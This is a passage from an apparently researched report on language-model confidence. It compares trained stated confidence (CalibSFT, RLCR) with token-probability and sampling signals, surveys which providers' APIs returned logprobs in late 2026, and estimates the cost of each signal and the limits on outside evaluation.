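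Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each math question, they sample 50 responses from the model and compute the share that are correct, $s$. The target confidence for a response is

$$c^* = 0.5s + 0.5z,$$

where $z$ is again 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If 60% of the responses are correct, each correct one gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one a target of 0.3. The average is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, the success rate on the question.

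About 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, which could have led the model to state only two confidence values, as in Cacioli's experiment. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore chose the same number of responses for each target value. The model learned confidence from all the chosen responses but learned reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

The table shows averages for Qwen3 8B on eight math sets and eight other sets. All training used math problems.

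| Training | Math accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

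Starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested. It also made the stated probabilities more varied. The three most common values accounted for about two thirds of math responses after RLCR alone, but only about a fifth when CalibSFT came first.

### Whether training closes the gap between the signals

Training can make stated confidence about as informative as token confidence, or more so. On HotpotQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 after RLCR, compared with 0.50 for a model trained for correctness. The correctness-trained model's token confidence was slightly better, at 0.72, but on the six other datasets it scored 0.60, below the 0.68 for RLCR's stated confidence. In Cacioli's study, stated confidence after training (0.774) also beat the entropy of the original model's first token (0.701). Linear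 probes on the original model's activations reached 0.837, so the stated confidence still did not reflect all the available information.

These comparisons don't show that the signals agree after training, because the token scores come from models without the confidence training. There is also little reason to expect agreement, since the RLCR reward scores only the answer and the stated number, and an answer's token probabilities can stay near 1 after the reasoning has named that answer. In the correctness-trained model, token confidence ranked answers best on HotpotQA but had an ECE of 0.36. Lin and colleagues found that, across sub-tasks, the errors of trained stated confidence correlated only moderately with those of the answer's logprob.

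Wang, Luo and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improves confidence from token probabilities and from repeated samples. With RLCR, the AUROC on math rose from 0.836 to 0.877 for the token-based score and from 0.854 to 0.876 for the sampling-based one. However, both scores are variants of stated confidence. The token-based score averages over the digits the model might write in its confidence field and doesn't use the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The sampling-based score averages the confidences stated with the most common answer, rather than measuring how often that answer appears. The gains therefore show that stated confidence improved under three ways of reading it, but they are not evidence about answer-token probabilities or sampling frequency as separate signals.

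### What carries over to new tasks

Calibration gains carry over only in part to other datasets. RLCR trained on HotpotQA halved the base model's ECE on the six other datasets to 0.21, which is still large. Supervised training on its own carried over less well in Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests. CalibSFT lowered ECE on the non-math sets but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so the stated probabilities became less extreme but worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised AUROC above its original level.

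Training can also make a model too cautious on easy questions. CalibSFT raised ECE on GSM8K from 0.034 to 0.306, although the model still got almost 95% of the problems right. Adding RLCR lowered ECE to 0.028.

A stricter test measures how many answers a system can accept while keeping the error rate below a limit. Wang, Luo and colleagues used half the questions to choose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee, then applied it to the other half. On math, with a 10% limit, the system could accept 31.4% of answers after RLCR alone and 62.6% when CalibSFT came first. On the other sets, no threshold met the guarantee for RLCR alone, even with a 20% limit. With CalibSFT first, the system could accept 20.3% of answers, while a perfect ranking would have allowed 54.5%.

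Improving calibration sometimes lowers accuracy on other tasks. Before one of their math runs, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on uncertainty analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 500 problems. This step raised AUROC on math from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the fine-tuning made the model forget other skills.

Cacioli found the opposite on MMLU. After training on trivia, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.535 to 0.616. Such a large gain in accuracy probably reflects the new answer format more than new knowledge. The control model with shuffled targets can't confirm this because it gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 questions.

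### The model's own limits or the difficulty of the question

A model could learn to state good probabilities just by recognizing hard questions. Lin and colleagues' training targets encouraged this, since every answer in a sub-task had the same target. To test whether GPT-3 had learned only this, they fitted a simple regression that predicted confidence from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. A version of GPT-3 trained to state its confidence as one of five words had learned more than these surface features. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was 0.127, compared with 0.177 for the regression. On questions with many correct answers, its advantage was small, with a score of 0.290 compared with 0.297.

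CalibSFT's target mixes the two kinds of information. Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the mixture on a smaller training set. These results are from before any reinforcement learning.

| Target confidence | AUROC, math | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the question only | 0.733 | 0.572 |
| Half success rate, half correctness | 0.797 | 0.678 |
| Correctness of the response only | 0.681 | 0.592 |

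Information about the particular response helped, especially outside math, but worked best combined with the success rate. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, a score that depended only on the question reached an AUROC of 0.83, so even the higher AUROCs don't prove that a model can judge its own answers.

Damani and colleagues tested more directly whether confidence depends on the answer. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer and added up the averages. Only one answer can be correct, so the total should be at most 1. If a model simply stated its 60% success rate on such questions for every answer, two competing answers would total 1.2. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered around 1. On the unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though closer to 1 than after training on correctness alone. Totals near 1 suggest that confidence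 depends on the answer, but several low confidences on a hard question could also add up to 1.

Neither test shows whether a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge or how hard the question is for similar models. Kadavath and colleagues separated these for P(IK) by comparing two models. The same comparison for trained stated confidence would show whether each model is more confident on questions only it can answer.

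## What access and cost each signal requires

Training a model to state better probabilities requires access to its weights or a provider's training service. Most users of the leading models have neither; they send text to a company's service and get text back, sometimes with logprobs. The table shows what each kind of access makes possible.

| Access | Signals |
|---|---|
| Text only | Verbalized confidence, sampling frequency, a rough P(True) from repeated verdicts |
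| Logprobs of the sampled tokens | Token confidence for the model's own answer |
| Logprobs of the likeliest alternatives | P(True) read directly, probabilities of option letters |
| Logprobs of text the user supplies | Token confidence for any answer in any scoring context |
| A provider's training service | Trained stated confidence, including a stated form of P(IK) |
| Full weights | All of the above, a P(IK) head, linear probes, changes to activations |

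Repeated verdicts are a poor substitute for a P(True) read from logprobs. Ten verdicts can't reliably distinguish a P(True) of 0.97 from one of 0.999, because all ten will be "True" 74% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second. Xie and colleagues' results for Qwen3 4B show that such small differences can help rank answers.

### Three kinds of logprobs

Services that return token log probabilities usually have two settings for them. In the *gateway api* reference from nexos.ai, `logprobs` returns the log probability of each token the model generated, and `top_logprobs` also returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

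Access to only the generated tokens' probabilities is enough for token confidence, but it gives P(True) only when the model writes "True". If the model writes "False" with a probability of 0.7, P(True) could be anything from 0 to 0.3, because other tokens may hold some or all of the remaining probability.

If a token is missing from a list of the $k$ most likely tokens, its probability is at most $1/(k+1)$, because at least $k$ other tokens are at least as probable. This upper bound is 0.048 for a list of 20 tokens and 0.167 for a list of five. Treating a missing token's probability as 0, as Xie and colleagues do, therefore introduces a small error with a long list and a possibly large one with a short list.

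Some models have returned logprobs for the tokens they wrote without reliably returning them for alternative tokens. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned logprobs for the tokens they wrote. GPT-5.1 also returned five alternatives, but in one user's survey, asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more caused a server error. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. For a time, then, developers could compute token confidence for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but not the normalized P(True), which needs the alternatives.

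Neither setting returns logprobs for text that the user supplies. Kim and Kang needed these to score the same answer in three contexts, and Phalod needed them to compare the likelihoods of multiple-choice options. If a service lets the user write the start of the model's reply, the user can get them slowly by supplying the answer one token at a time and looking for the next token in the list of alternatives. A thirty-token answer takes thirty calls, and the method fails at the first token that isn't on the list.

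### Training without the weights

A P(IK) head and a linear probe both read the network's activations, which a text-only service doesn't provide. But a user with access to a training service can get something close to P(IK) by training the model to write its success rate on each question, much as Kadavath and colleagues tried before they settled on the head. Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3 to state its confidence.

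When GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's latest model, the company's documentation listed guides to supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning could in principle use a reward like the one Damani and colleagues designed, provided the grader can read both the answer and the stated confidence. The newest models may not support any of these methods. *How to Use GPT-6 Astra API* (Maren, 2026), a guide from a company that resells access, lists fine-tuning as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra.

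### What providers offered in late 2026

OpenAI published a developer guide to logprobs in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did not support logprobs or custom temperature and top-p values at its release on September 3, 2026.

For the rest of the family, access to logprobs depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for logprobs, temperature and top-p unless effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't get logprobs from either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so they presumably return logprobs at that setting, although OpenAI doesn't promise this in the guide. OpenAI didn't mention logprobs in the changelog when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, so it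 is unclear whether those models return them.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers using Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists both logprob settings, which request token probabilities, as "ignored". Each request can return only one completion, temperature can't exceed 1, and the seed, a number meant to make sampling repeatable, has no effect. These limits apply to the compatibility layer, and Anthropic recommends its own interface for most uses. Tao and colleagues also had no token probabilities for Claude in their 2025 comparison.

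The evidence on Google is thinner. J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs through either of the company's services, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. It gave no reason and did not cover Gemini 4.

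### A service that returns a probability

OpenAI does sell one kind of probability through its Decisions API, released in October. The API uses GPT-6 Luna for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A developer can request a choice between options, a score on a rubric, or a "predicate", which is an estimated probability that some condition is true (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). In *Release*, a post about software for using the API, Willison (2026) asked whether a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0.

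The condition could also be that a proposed answer is correct. This is close to P(True), except that GPT-6 Luna judges the answer whichever model wrote it. If GPT-6 Astra wrote the answer, a small model is checking a large one, which was harder in Kadavath and colleagues' tests than the reverse.

Early tests of such services show that a probability from an API still needs checking. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) compared six decision models on 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent's work, each of which people had labelled as a pass or a failure. OpenAI's model separated passes from failures best, but Husain and Saha warn against using the default threshold of 0.50 without testing it. In their example, a model that gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every pass a score of 0.10 ranks the cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but catches no failures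 at that threshold.

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, measured the calibration of Jev, a rival decision model from TypeSafe. Jev sorted each message into one of 77 categories. Its answers were right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. Fitting a single temperature required only 50 labelled messages and cut the calibration error by a third.

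### Why providers withhold logprobs

Logprobs reveal information about the model that produced them. The last layer of a language model computes the logits $z$ for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of activations $h$:

$$z = Wh$$

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and $h$ has 5,000 numbers, the logits can vary in at most 5,000 independent directions, however many prompts a user sends. A user who collects enough complete outputs can therefore learn the width of the network and something about the weights $W$. A list of 20 alternatives reveals much less.

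Token log probabilities (logprobs) also help others copy a model. A developer can train a new model on another model's responses, and probabilities contain more information than text does. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-token example, "all" has a probability of 0.44. One sampled response shows only which token came up. Estimating the 0.44 with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 400 samples, while a single response with logprobs gives all four values. Withholding logprobs makes each response less useful for copying the model, though developers can still train on the text.

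Both are good reasons to withhold logprobs, but we can only guess whether they explain the decisions of 2026. OpenAI gives no reason in its changelog entry for GPT-6 Astra or in its GPT-6 guide, and Anthropic lists the settings as ignored without saying why. The copying explanation also fits OpenAI's rule only in part, because the rule removes control of temperature along with logprobs, and the availability of both depends on whether the model reasons. Perhaps an unusual temperature disrupts long reasoning, or perhaps OpenAI considers the probabilities of a final answer uninformative once the reasoning has settled it. The experiments by Fu and colleagues and by Welch and colleagues would support the second explanation.

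### The cost of 1,000 questions

Suppose a user has 1,000 factual questions, each with a 200-token prompt and a 20-token answer. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number adds 20 tokens to each prompt and five to each reply. A P(True) check sends 250 tokens per question and gets one back.

The table shows the cost at OpenAI's standard prices for two models. GPT-6 Sol, which answers without reasoning in this comparison, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 and $50 for the larger model. The Astra column assumes that the model writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before each answer and that OpenAI charges for them as output.

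| | Model calls | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers alone | 1,000 | $0.60 | $103 |
| Token confidence | None extra | $0 extra, if logprobs are available | Not available |
| Stated number in the same reply | None extra | $0.09 extra | $0.45 extra |
| P(True) | 1,000 extra | $0.51 extra | Not available |
| Sampling frequency, ten answers each | 10,000 in total | $6.00 in total | $1,030 in total |

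P(True) nearly doubles the cost of short answers because the second prompt repeats the question. It would add proportionally much less to the cost of a long response. With GPT-6 Astra, a user could still ask for a written verdict in a second call, but couldn't turn off the model's reasoning. If the model wrote 200 tokens of reasoning per verdict, 1,000 verdicts would cost about $12.50. The same checks would cost 2.5 cents through the Decisions API, which Willison reports charges 10 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output.

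Sampling frequency is by far the most expensive signal, and it is hard to use fewer samples because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Some services return several completions for one request. If a provider charged for the prompt only once, ten samples from GPT-6 Sol would cost $2.40 instead of $6.00. Anthropic's compatibility layer allows only one completion per request, so this saving isn't possible there. Wang, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another, which doubles the number of answers to 20,000 if both batches have ten.

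The program also has to group the samples by meaning. Ten answers per question form 45 pairs, and the method of Kuhn and colleagues checks each pair in both directions, so 1,000 questions could need 90,000 runs of a classifier. The classifier is small, and fewer runs are needed if the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. For answers that are single letters or numbers, plain text matching is enough.

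P(IK) takes a lot of computation to set up but little to use. With 30 graded answers per question, as Kadavath and colleagues used, 1,000 training questions take 30,000 answers. That is as many as ten-sample frequencies need for 3,000 questions, and training the head or probe takes further computation. Once trained, it needs only one pass over each question and no written answer. A company that handles millions of similar questions would quickly make up for the initial computation, but a researcher with one test set would not.

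These figures exclude the cost of grading answers, which any correction fitted to data requires. If experts have to do the grading, even 50 answers may cost more than the model calls.

### Fixed temperatures and hidden reasoning

Sampling works without logprobs, but the frequency of each answer depends on the temperature the service used. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. The first answer then appears about 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 64% of the time at 1.5. A user can avoid this distortion by setting the temperature to 1, or correct for it if the temperature is fixed but known. With GPT-6 Astra, the user can't choose the temperature. If OpenAI fixed it at 1 and doesn't limit which tokens can be sampled, the frequencies estimate the model's probabilities correctly. If it uses another value, they are too extreme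 or too even, and the user can't tell which from repeated sampling. The correction is also harder for long responses, because the temperature affects every token of the reasoning.

A correction fitted on labelled questions can compensate for a fixed distortion like this, but only while the provider keeps the same settings and the user keeps the same reasoning effort. Frequencies measured at low effort don't apply at high effort, because more reasoning changes which answers the model reaches.

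Sampling still works fairly well when a model's reasoning is hidden, because the user only needs to count final answers, and their frequencies already average over the reasoning. The hidden reasoning does add to the price, as the Astra column shows, and it can conceal steps that change what the frequencies mean. For example, a service might privately make five attempts at every question and return the most common answer. If each attempt has a 70% chance of giving one answer and otherwise gives the same alternative, the service returns the first answer 84% of the time. That figure is correct for the service but overstates how consistent the underlying model is.

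Hidden reasoning limits token confidence more than verbalized confidence. Even if a provider returned logprobs for the final answer, they would be conditional on reasoning that the user can't see. Ma and colleagues' whole-response averages and Welch and colleagues' masking both need the full text.

### What outside evaluators cannot check

An evaluator with text access can test whether answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time, and whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. If a closed model doesn't provide logprobs, the evaluator can test little else. They can't find out whether token probabilities would have ranked the same answers better, so only OpenAI can make this field's main comparison for GPT-6 Astra.

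Some models allow an evaluator to obtain logprobs by turning reasoning off, but those logprobs apply only to answers given without reasoning. With GPT-6 Sol at an effort of "none", for example, the answers may be less accurate than those its users see and have quite different probabilities.

The effects of preference fine-tuning are even harder to study from outside, since the clearest tests compare a chat model with its own base model. OpenAI published that comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, but outsiders can't repeat it for a closed model released without its base version. They also can't probe a closed model's internal activations, so they can't check whether its stated confidence is as detached from its internal accuracy signal as Miao and Ungar found in open models.

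Even the available tests can give misleading results. Anthropic's compatibility layer silently ignores most unsupported settings and lowers any temperature above 1 to 1. An evaluator who used it to compare Claude at temperatures of 1 and 1.5 would see no error message and might conclude that temperature makes no difference. Providers also update models without renaming them. OpenAI updated the model it calls `chat-latest` on October 7 and again on November 24, so a calibration curve measured under that name in early November may not apply in December.

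Developers could fill part of this gap without releasing logprobs by publishing calibration results for both token probabilities and stated confidence on the same answers. They now rarely publish either set of results.
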